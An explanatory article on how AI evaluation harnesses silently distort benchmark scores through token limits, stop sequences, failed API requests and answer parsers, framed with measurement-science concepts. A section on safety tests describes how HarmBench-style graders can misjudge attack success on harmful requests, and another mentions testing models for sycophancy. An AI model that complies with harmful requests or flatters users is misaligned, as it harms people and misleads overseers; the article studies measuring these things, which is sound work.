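# Silent failures in AI evaluation harnesses and how measurement science could catch them

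## How an evaluation harness produces a score

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a test on an AI model. It sends questions to the model, collects and grades the responses, and calculates a score, usually a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability. The score depends on the harness's many settings and its code as well as on the model, though people commonly read it as a property of the model alone. An error in the settings or code can change the score without stopping the run.

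A benchmark is a test made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring them. Each question or task is an item, and a single attempt by a model at an item is a trial. The transcript is the full stored record of a trial, including the prompt and the output.

### One question, five stages

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five stages: dataset, prompt, inference (the model producing its output), extraction and scoring, and aggregation. An invented question can illustrate these stages: "Which network port does encrypted web traffic use by default?" The options are (A) 21, (B) 80, (C) 443 and (D) 8080, and the answer key gives C.

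The item starts as a line in a dataset. People wrote it, decided that C was the right answer, and chose to include it in the scored set. The scored set can be much smaller than the benchmark as described. SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, is described as having 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released and only 661 of those are in English, so Berriche and colleagues scored 661.

Next the harness pastes the question into a prompt template. There is no standard wording, even for simple tests. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the templates that several popular code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. EleutherAI's library ends the prompt with a request to think step by step. One of OpenAI's libraries requires the last line to be "Answer:" followed by a letter, while another OpenAI script requires only that the final answer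 be a letter. For chat models, the harness also adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

At the third stage the harness sends the prompt to the model and records its output. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, a maximum length in tokens (fragments of words), and any stop sequences, which are strings that end the output as soon as they appear. Defaults again differ between libraries, and Epoch AI found temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in those it compared. The model often runs on another company's servers, which makes that company's software part of the measurement too. If the item is a long task such as repairing a program, this stage becomes a loop in which the model issues commands and reads the results. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing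 real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11%.

Suppose the model writes three sentences of reasoning and ends with "so the answer is (C)". A parser, the code that finds the final answer in the output, has to extract the C. Many parsers are regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. A tolerant pattern finds the letter, and the grader compares it with the key and marks the trial correct. A strict pattern that accepts only "Answer: C" finds nothing, and the trial becomes an invalid response, one from which the harness gets no gradable answer. Depending on its rules, the harness might count the trial as wrong or leave it out of the total. On coding benchmarks, the grader is usually a test suite that runs the model's program, and for open-ended answers it is often a second language model, called a judge model.

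Finally, the harness aggregates the marks for individual items into a score for each task, then combines the task scores into one figure. If the model got 150 of 200 items right, and every item counts equally, the published score is 75%.

### The formula and the audit behind it

Berriche and colleagues write the whole procedure as a set of nested functions. For one model, m, on one benchmark,

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

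where S is the reported score. The formula reads from the inside out: the dataset D goes into the prompt stage P, the prompts and the model go into the inference stage I, and so on outwards. The table gives the settings that the researchers recorded at each stage, nine in all, and the number of problems they identified there.

| Letter | Stage | Settings recorded | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
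| D | Dataset | none (items and answer key) | 2 |
| P | Prompt | prompt template; chat formatting | 3 |
| I | Inference | decoding (temperature and similar); maximum length; stop sequences | 3 |
| E | Extraction and scoring | extraction rule; scoring rule; treatment of the denominator | 4 |
| A | Aggregation | aggregation rule | 3 |

The notation simplifies a little, since the grader in E also needs the answer key from D, but it shows that each stage otherwise works only on what the previous stage produces. If the output breaks off before the model has named an answer, no parser can recover one. The location of a fault also determines how it can be repaired. When the fault is in E or A, an evaluator who kept the transcripts can correct the code and score the same outputs again, so any change in the result comes from the correction alone. When it is in P or I, the model has to answer again,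 and the new score reflects new outputs. Berriche and colleagues call these two kinds of analysis re-scoring and re-generation.

Their September 2026 study audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which together contain 23 tasks and 48,662 scored questions. RedSage-Bench accounts for 30,000 of the questions and MMLU-CS for only 100. The team tested ten models: two proprietary models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with downloadable weights, and four models specialised for cybersecurity.

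For each benchmark, the researchers reconstructed the procedure twice, once from the documentation and once from the released code, and noted where the two disagreed. For 44 of the 72 settings (nine for each of eight benchmarks), the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce what the original evaluators had done. Where they could, the researchers then changed one setting while holding the rest fixed and measured how much the score changed. They also built their own harness, which applies the same conventions to all eight benchmarks.

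The result was a list of 15 failure modes, which they define as recurring features of the evaluation procedure that can change scores without a matching change in what the model can do. They checked all eight benchmarks for each failure mode and recorded 34 occurrences among the 120 combinations, with at least two in every benchmark. The largest effect was a change of more than 80 percentage points in a model's score.

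It is unclear how far this carries over to other fields. The team chose cybersecurity partly because faults are unusually easy to see there. Public vulnerability databases supply many of the answers, and many answers have a fixed format that a program can check. Benchmarks in the field also follow very different conventions. Both features make an audit likely to find problems, and the researchers describe their failure rates as specific to these benchmarks. They suggest that the mechanical faults, such as those involving length limits and parsers, may occur elsewhere, but they did not test this.

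### What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure is a fault in the harness that changes the score while the run appears to finish normally. If the program crashes halfway through, somebody notices and fixes it. But if the strict parser from the example discards 20 of the 150 correct answers and the harness counts them as wrong, the run still completes, the log shows no errors, and the report gives 65% instead of 75%.

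This is narrower than the audit's idea of a failure mode. One of its 15 failure modes is that a benchmark covers only a narrow range of abilities, which no software repair would fix. Another is the difference between two legitimate ways of scoring a multiple-choice question. Calling something a fault requires knowing what the harness was supposed to do. A parser that rejects a right answer because of its layout is working properly if the benchmark tests whether models follow formatting instructions. Berriche and colleagues therefore checked the stated purpose of all eight benchmarks and treated such rejections as errors only after finding that none was intended to measure formatting.

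Chance is one of two other things that make scores differ and are easy to confuse with faults. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, the same model can answer the same item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. When Epoch AI ran the open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied over a similar range even when nothing in the setup changed.

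If a model has a 77% chance of getting each of 198 items right, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so a six-point gap between two single runs could easily be due to chance. (The standard deviation is lower if the model always gets some items right and always gets others wrong.) Averaging 16 runs cuts this random error to a quarter. Averaging does not correct for the strict parser, which discards correct answers in every run.

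The other is a disclosed difference in setup, and ARC-AGI-3 provides a large one. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses for it. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. In November 2026 a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

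This gap of almost 30 points is larger than many faults produce, but it is not the result of a fault. ARC Prize reports and labels both kinds of result because one compares models under identical, minimal conditions and the other measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it.

It is debatable which of the two is the better measure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) opens with the company's puzzlement at the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which tripled once the harness retained reasoning and condensed conversations. From OpenAI's perspective, the standard setup seems to prevent the model from showing its real ability. ARC Prize keeps that setup because it believes a future general intelligence ought to solve the games under those conditions. The labels make this disagreement visible to readers.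 If someone drops them and compares one model's 100% with another model's standard score, readers are misled as badly as they would be by a broken parser.

### A kitchen scale

Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact words for these distinctions. Suppose the quantity to be measured is the mass of a bag of flour, which is exactly 1,000 grams. A kitchen scale shows 1,030 grams because someone set its zero point wrongly. That 30-gram error is a bias, an error that pushes measurements in the same direction every time.

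Repeated weighings of the bag give readings of 1,030, 1,031, 1,029 and 1,030. The scale has excellent repeatability, which is how closely results agree when the same measurement is repeated under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the conditions change, for instance when a neighbour weighs the bag on a different scale. An international standard, ISO 5725, lists five conditions that tests of repeatability hold constant and tests of reproducibility allow to vary: the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the time between measurements.

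The scale with the wrong zero is thus highly repeatable and wrong by 30 grams, and a little algebra shows that there is no contradiction. Write each reading as

reading = true value + bias + random error

and subtract one reading from another. The true value cancels, and so does the bias. Only the random errors remain. However many times the cook weighs the flour, the spread of the readings contains no information about the bias, and averaging them gives an ever more precise estimate of 1,030. To find the fault, the cook needs something from outside: an object whose mass is already known, or a second scale that does not share the defect.

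With the model's temperature set to zero, a harness with a faulty parser may return an identical score on every run, and an evaluator could easily mistake that stability for quality. A second laboratory that downloads the same code reproduces the fault, so agreement between laboratories counts as evidence only when they differ in the part that is broken.

A scale that reads 30 grams heavy still shows correctly which of two bags weighs more, because both readings contain the same error. A harness can get even the ranking wrong, because its error often depends on the model. For example, a strict parser correctly scores a model that writes "Answer: C" but marks many correct answers wrong when a model phrases its conclusion differently.

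It is also harder to define the quantity being measured, because nobody can look up a model's true skill at cybersecurity. For finding silent failures, it is enough to use the score that the stated procedure would give if every stage worked as intended. A harness can work perfectly and still run a poor test, but whether the score predicts anything useful about the model in real use is a question of validity, which Berriche and colleagues expressly set aside.

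### The proposal to borrow from metrology

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) made an early case for treating benchmarks as measuring instruments. Scientists in other fields, they argued, report a mass or a length with the characteristics of the device that measured it, whereas AI researchers routinely compared systems without asking whether the benchmark could distinguish them. Their example was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. When they collected the ratings again, some had changed greatly. The rating for "Arafat" and "peace", for example, fell from 6.73 to 1.19 on a ten-point scale. They also concluded that WS353 was too imprecise to separate four published systems that researchers had ranked with it. They examined the dataset stage, meaning the answer key and the people behind it, and did not look for faults in the scoring software.

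In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went further and called for a separate profession of "model metrology". They compared current AI evaluation to the early seventeenth century, when scientists who used microscopes and telescopes also had to build them. Their main complaint was that benchmarks fail to predict how a model will perform in actual use, so their argument, too, is chiefly about validity.

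*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has a section on metrology. The document grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and it says that current approaches to assessing AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has no such section, but it says that results may depend substantially on the evaluation setup, and it asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success. Such documentation would reveal a difference like the one on ARC-AGI-3. It would help less with a faulty parser, because evaluators can document only the settings they know about.

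## Outputs that are cut short or never generated

During inference, a length limit or stop sequence may truncate a model's output, ending it before the answer is complete. A request can also fail, so the model generates nothing. The harness usually still receives some text, if only an empty string or an error message, and grades it like any other output.

### Token limits

When a model's output reaches the request's token limit, the serving software stops generation and returns the text produced so far, even if it breaks off mid-sentence. Many services also return a short code for why the output ended, typically "stop" if the model finished by itself and "length" if it hit the limit. If the harness ignores this code, the fragment goes to the parser, which finds no answer, and the grader marks the trial wrong.

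*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Verma ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on all 1,319 test questions and changed only the limit.

| Token limit | Outputs that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

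With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of outputs finished before the limit, but 51.55% were marked correct. At least a tenth of the outputs were therefore cut off and still marked correct. Perhaps the model had already given its answer and was still writing, or the parser extracted the right number from unfinished working. An evaluator needs to count both missing answers and outputs that hit the limit, because the two overlap only partly.

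Token limits affect reasoning models most, because these models write out their working before they answer, often at great length, and the working counts towards the same limit as the answer. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the average output contained 256 tokens of reasoning and no answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% at the same limit without reasoning. Another of Verma's books, *What Broke & Why* (2026), explains that this tends to happen when evaluators copy the limit from a setup for models that do not reason, where it was more than enough.

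A token limit that suits one test can also be far too low for another. *DiffAdapt* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The model's longest responses were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME24, a set of competition problems. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) limited the same model to 2,048 tokens per answer on four reasoning benchmarks. The model hit the limit in 93.3% of trials, and its average accuracy was 31.94%, compared with 62.4% when the limit was about 8,000 tokens.

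Larger models also run out of tokens. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort used up its tokens on 3% to 25% of binary addition problems, depending on how the researchers wrote the numbers. This happened most often on problems of intermediate size, so accuracy sometimes rose as the problems got longer. Without the truncation counts, a reader could easily mistake this rise for a peculiarity of the model's arithmetic.

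Models can reach their token limit before answering, even with reasoning mode off. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) disabled reasoning mode and gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models the same limit of 2,048 tokens. They tested each model on 150 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 150 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. On MATH, 49 of 450 Qwen outputs (10.9%) hit the limit without giving a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek outputs (1.7%). None of the 750 ARC-Challenge outputs did.

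Yang and Hou then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, which produced all five missing answers, three of them correct. They did not repeat the MATH test with the Qwen models at that limit, so it is unknown how many of those 49 lost answers would have been correct. The experiment does show that the same limit can affect some models more than others.

### How far truncation moves a score

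Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model would get 800 of them right if it could always finish. The limit cuts off 150 outputs before the answer, and the harness marks all of these wrong. If truncation has nothing to do with difficulty, the model would have got 80% of the 150 right, which is 120 items. Its score falls to 680 out of 1,000, or 68%. In general,

score = p − c × q

where p is the true accuracy, c is the share of items cut off, and q is the share of those items that the model would have answered correctly with more room.

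In practice q is probably lower than p, because harder problems tend to need longer working. If q is 40%, the model loses only 60 correct answers and scores 74%. If it would have failed all 150 items anyway, the score stays at 80%, and if it would have got them all right, the score drops to 65%. An evaluator who sees a score of 68% with 15% of items cut off therefore knows only that the true accuracy is between 68% and 83%.

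Leaving the cut-off trials out of the total does not solve the problem. With q at 40%, the model would score 740 out of 850, or 87%, which is too high because the remaining items are easier. To find q, the evaluator has to rerun the cut-off items with a higher limit. Yang and Hou's DeepSeek result gives a q of 60%, but it is based on only five items, far too few for a reliable estimate.

A higher limit may not remove the problem entirely. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the limit in 95.7% of trials on one set of tasks. Raising the limit to 24,287 tokens reduced this to 8.1%, but the trials that still hit it had a pass rate 28 percentage points below the rest. Truncation accounts for part of that gap, but harder items may also contribute, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

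Because c varies between models, truncation can change their ranking. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. At the highest limit, Qwen-3 32B was cut off on 59.7% of GPQA-Diamond questions, while Llama-3.3 70B was cut off on 0.5%. On a set of 500 MATH problems, GPT-OSS 20B came first with 71% when truncated outputs counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B came first with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished.

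Guedes de Souza and Panisson reasonably regard both rankings as legitimate. A company that pays by the token may well want to know which model does best within 4,096 tokens. The limit becomes a fault when the evaluator meant to measure what a model can solve and did not notice that the model was running out of tokens.

They also report that some models lost correct answers as the limit rose, even among finished outputs, and they attribute this to overthinking. That explanation is doubtful because they ran the models at temperature zero, where a model that finishes in 500 tokens should write the same text whether the limit is 512 or 1,024. Small variations in the hosted service seem a more likely cause.

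Verma advises raising the limit on a sample of items until truncation is close to zero and the score levels off. The evaluator should then publish the limit, the distribution of output lengths and the truncation rate, which is also useful to chart over time.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether reasoning models had failed a set of puzzles because of output limits or weak reasoning, and the dispute attracted wide attention. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had tested the models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all.

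The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. The Apple team saw this as a limit on reasoning. As evidence, the team pointed out that the models wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached that size, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm made little difference.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. It argued that the test had caused the collapse. The full list of moves for a large tower would not fit within the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list was getting too long. Models could handle 15 disks when asked to write a short program that prints the moves. The reply also showed that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later explained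 that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

The Apple team allowed 64,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 needs about 82,000, so a full answer would not fit from 13 disks upwards. But leading models were already failing at around ten disks, where the list of moves needs only about 10,000 tokens. The limit can explain failures on the largest towers, but not why the collapse began at around ten disks.

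Cases where a model stopped on its own before reaching any limit are harder to classify. Failing to write out a thousand moves does not prove that the model could not work them out, though defenders of the Apple team could argue that following a long procedure without slipping is part of reasoning. Lawsen's program test avoids the long list, but textbooks often include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model may have memorized one.

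### Stop sequences

Models without chat training often answer a question and then generate another one. Evaluators use stop sequences to prevent this, but these work only if the chosen string never appears before the end of the answer, which depends on how each model writes.

RedSage-Bench, the largest benchmark in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, stops the output at the first newline. This doesn't affect a model that immediately writes "C", but Qwen3.6 begins with a block of reasoning that contains a newline, so the harness received empty outputs and the model scored 0.0%. After the researchers corrected the setup, it scored 85.9%, with gains of 81.4 to 90.1 percentage points on the five tasks.

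The stop sequence may not account for that whole difference, because the researchers also raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048 and tested the two changes together, according to the audit's record of settings. A 100-token limit would probably have cut off much of the reasoning even without the stop sequence. Other evaluators would have had trouble spotting the stop sequence, since none of the eight benchmarks' documentation specified one.

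An earlier case affected a whole public ranking. In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, added a test called DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard. In DROP, models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traced the low scores to two faults.

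The first was that the harness used a full stop as its stop sequence. If the answer was 12.25, the output ended at "12", and no model got any decimal answer right. When the answer was a whole number, a model could give it correctly and then imitate the next passage until it reached a full stop. The extra words lowered the score, because DROP's main metric measures the overlap between the words in the output and those in the answer. Stronger models lost more because they copied the format of the examples more closely.

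The second fault was in the code that converts numbers to a standard form before comparing them. It changed "10" in the answer key to "10.0". But if a line break followed the number in a model's output, the code treated the number and the next word as one string. It then did not convert the number, so a correct answer of 10 failed to match.

As a test, Hugging Face cut the stored outputs at the first newline and scored them again. The new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other benchmarks. Cutting the outputs removed the surplus text, but it could not restore digits that were missing because generation had stopped too early. The company estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The leaderboard's last full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face removed DROP instead. The harness had closely followed DROP's official code,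 so comparing the two would not have revealed every fault.

The same leaderboard stopped GSM8K outputs at a colon. In *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user described a model asked to average three typing speeds. Its output ended at "divide by 3:", just before the correct answer, 52. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* later acknowledged that stopping at the colon had unfairly lowered the scores of many models that wrote at length.

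### Failed requests

SecEval, another benchmark in the Berriche audit, allows five tokens for each answer, which is enough for a few letters. The researchers used GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft Azure service that does not accept a limit below 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests with an error message. The harness stored these messages as if the model had written them, and the parser searched them for the letters A to D. The letters it found happened to match the answer key on about seven items, giving GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

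SecEval has 1,262 questions with one correct letter and 927 with more than one. Choosing a single letter at random would get about a quarter of the 1,262 right, which is 14% of the whole test. The score of 0.3% is so far below guessing that it strongly suggests a fault in the harness.

When only some requests fail, the score can still look plausible. Epoch AI found several such problems when it ran the same open-weight models through different hosting companies. Some companies returned errors when requests arrived too quickly, and some sent empty or incomplete responses well below the token limit. Others applied a lower limit than they advertised, so an evaluator could request enough tokens, record that setting correctly and still get truncated outputs. The model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, which some companies do not allow.

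In this experiment, Epoch AI tried each item up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, because it wanted to see how much the hosting company affected the score. It normally makes sure that no errors remain in the results on its public benchmarking hub. Epoch AI also found that hosting companies served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, which is awkward for evaluators because they most want results when a model has just come out.

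### Output length in safety tests

A missing answer almost always counts against a model in a test of ability, but in a safety test it can count for or against the model, depending on the grader.

HarmBench tests whether attackers can get models to carry out harmful requests, and its main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Many earlier studies used a simple grader that searched the output for set phrases, mainly refusals such as "I cannot help", and counted the attack as a success if it found none. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of tokens a model generated could change the success rate under this kind of grader by up to 30%. Earlier studies had not used a standard number of tokens, so their results were not comparable.

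Under the grader's rule, truncation can make a model look less safe. Suppose someone asks for a program that secretly records keystrokes. The model begins "Sure, here is an overview", explains in general terms what such programs do, and then declines to write one. If the limit cuts off the output before the refusal, the grader finds no refusal phrase and records a successful attack.

HarmBench replaced the phrase search with a classifier, a language model trained to recognise the harmful behaviour itself. Its criteria exclude vague or very short instances, and if the request was for code, the output must contain code. Truncation can therefore make a model look safer. If a model would write the program but starts with a long introduction, a low output limit can cut off the code, and the classifier then records a failed attack. The same can happen if a model refuses at first and then complies.

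A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it answers may return an empty string. The phrase search would find no refusal and count the attack as successful, while the classifier should find nothing harmful and count it as failed. Overall, the classifier agrees with human judgements about 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the phrase search, but it can grade only the text it receives.

Mazeika and colleagues fixed the output length at 512 tokens so that the attack success rate would stabilize. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses their test items but lowers the limit to 300 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini. Even 512 tokens could be far too few for a reasoning model, which may use them all on reasoning before it answers. The attack success rate from HarmBench's classifier could then be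 low even though the model would have complied a few hundred tokens later.

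## Answers that the parser misreads

A model can give a complete, correct answer and still be marked wrong because the parser extracts the wrong part of the output or nothing at all. These faults are easier to study than truncation because the stored outputs still contain the answers, so an evaluator can rescore them with a second parser.

### How a parser picks an answer

Most parsers rely on regular expressions. For example, the pattern `Answer: ([A-D])` matches the word "Answer", a colon, a space and then one letter from A to D. The parser passes that letter to the grader. The pattern does not match "answer: C", because of the lowercase a, or "Answer: (C)", because of the bracket before the C.

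Suppose a model is asked the earlier question about the port for encrypted web traffic. The correct answer is C, and the model responds: "Ordinary web pages use (B), but encrypted traffic needs a different port. Answer: (C). Some test servers use (D) instead."

| Rule | Extracted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First letter in brackets | B | wrong |
| Last letter in brackets | D | wrong |
| "Answer: " followed directly by a letter | none | invalid |

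A human reader would see that the model chose C. Still, each parsing rule works for some models. Taking the first match works if the model gives its answer before explaining it, and taking the last match works if the model reasons first. Requiring a set format works if the model follows it exactly. Evaluators often combine rules, trying a strict one first and then a looser one if the strict rule finds no match.

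A harness can also use a second language model to extract the answer from the response. Berriche and colleagues do this in their harness, keeping the extracting model, its prompt and its temperature fixed. The extractor handles phrasings that nobody anticipated, but it can make mistakes, such as working out an answer that the response never gave. A regular expression is cruder, but it always treats the same text the same way, and anyone can check why it matched.

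A parser that extracts the wrong answer is harder to notice than one that extracts none. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, but the parser effectively picks a random letter for a fifth of the responses. The score is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25%, or 69%, and the log shows an answer for every trial. If the parser had found nothing in those responses and the harness had marked them wrong, the score would be 64%, but the log would show that a fifth of the trials were invalid.

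In the cybersecurity audit, the choice of extraction rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models. The median change among those eight was only 1.3 percentage points, but the largest was 79.7. An evaluator who tried two parsers on a few models could therefore conclude that the choice hardly matters, and then pick one that wipes out nearly all of another model's score.

### The dollar sign in GSM8K

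In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) came across a parsing fault while studying whether compressed models perform as well as the originals. Singh used a popular evaluation library that applies two filters to the same outputs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The strict filter requires the final number to follow four hash signs, as in `#### 18`, while the flexible filter accepts other layouts.

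On 1,000 outputs from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one. The model often wrote `#### $18`, and the dollar sign kept the strict filter from matching the answer. The strict filter found no answer in 617 responses, but Singh's own extractor marked 336 of them correct, which accounts for practically the whole difference.

Excluding the 617 responses would have given 232 correct out of 383, or 61%. This is much closer to the flexible score but still too high, and an evaluator who saw only the strict results could not tell how close it was.

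Singh then examined 200 problems individually. Switching to the strict filter changed the marks on 91 of them (45.5%), all from right to wrong, which lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 12.0%. Replacing the model with one of ten compressed versions changed the marks on 28.7% of the problems on average. A company that tested its original model with one filter and its compressed model with the other could thus mistake a difference in parsing for damage from compression.

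The direction of the changes helps identify their cause. When Singh instead moved the worked examples in the prompt into separate chat turns, 30 problems went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, because the model wrote new answers. All 91 changes between the flexible and strict filters went in one direction, as one would expect if the strict filter accepts only some of the answers the flexible filter accepts.

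The flexible filter can also make mistakes, since a loose rule can give credit for a number that the model did not intend as its answer. Singh's separate extractor makes it unlikely that such mistakes explain much of the gap. However, the study covers only one small model on one benchmark, and a model that never writes dollar signs would not lose marks this way.

### Reading the answer line first

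A scorer that searches a model's explanation for its answer can mistakenly pick an option that the model considered and rejected. It can also give credit because the explanation mentions the correct option, even if the model chose another.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek and tested them on 5,156 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic. They prompted the models to end every response with a line in a set format. The scorer reads that line first and searches the rest of the response only if the line is missing. They also report how often the scorer uses this looser search, so readers can judge how much of a score depends on it.

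The modified version of Qwen3.6 omitted the answer line from 18.2% of mathematics responses, 22.9% of common-sense responses and 46.3% of logic responses. The original model almost always included it. The table compares the two models' scores, first on all responses and then only on those with the answer line.

| Subject | Original, all | Greek version, all | Original, with line | Greek version, with line |
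|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Common sense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

Across all responses, the Greek version seems to have lost almost ten points in mathematics, but the loss nearly disappears among responses with an answer line. In common sense, four of the 6.6 points remain, so missing lines explain much less of that loss. However, the model may have left out the line more often on problems it found difficult. The remaining problems would then be easier, and the last column would make the Greek version look better than it is.

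Another apparent loss showed up in all 12 trained models, which seemed to do 3.0 points worse than the original on common sense. When the researchers asked the same questions with a more restricted answer format, the trained models did 1.7 points better. The agreement across the 12 models was weaker evidence of a loss than it seemed, because the first tests had all asked for answers in the same way.

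A fault can also occur before the parser looks for an answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models put their reasoning and their final answer in separate channels, and the harness has to split the two. In a test of Greek grammar and tone, a bug in this step left a channel marker in front of otherwise correct answers, so the judge model failed them. After the researchers fixed the bug and rejudged the answers, an apparent loss from training became a gain.

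### Parsing faults in a safety study

Most safety benchmarks test a model by sending it a question directly, but companies often use models inside scaffolds that split up tasks or check drafts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured whether scaffolds change the results of safety tests. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, and later documented where the study departed from the plan.

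The study tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered the same questions in four setups. The first was a direct request. In the second, called ReAct, the model could alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, the model wrote a draft, another copy of it criticised the draft, and the first copy could then revise it once. The fourth, map-reduce, split the question into sub-questions, sent each to a separate "worker" call and combined the results in a final call.

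There were 2,617 questions. BBQ supplied 800 about social bias, and TruthfulQA supplied 817 about common misconceptions. Another 500 tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses, and the last 500 tested whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. A parser extracted the answers to the first three sets, which are multiple-choice, and a judge model graded the refusals. (A simple keyword search for refusals would have distorted four of five exploratory findings.)

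Gringras tested six models in four setups on 2,617 questions, which made 62,808 trials, and removed 2,696 of them, leaving 60,112. The removed trials included 625 empty responses, most of which had hit the output limit. Another 2,000 were sycophancy trials in which an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. In 66 more, the stored prompt belonged to a different question.

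Overall, 75.9% of responses to direct requests were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Part of the map-reduce loss comes from the format of the questions. When the model splits a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually leaves out the answer options, so the workers don't receive them. Gringras added the options back for 200 questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4.

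Even without a scaffold, scores differ depending on whether a question has answer options. In a separate experiment with 220 questions in two formats, models gave unbiased answers to 94.3% of the BBQ questions with options and 99.2% without them. For sycophancy, the share of independent answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without them. A parser scored the first format and a judge model the second, so these gaps reflect the difference in scoring as well as any change in the models' answers.

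The two clearest faults were in a smaller side test of CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, three products for building AI agents. Gringras wrote the scoring code for this test after the main harness and under more time pressure.

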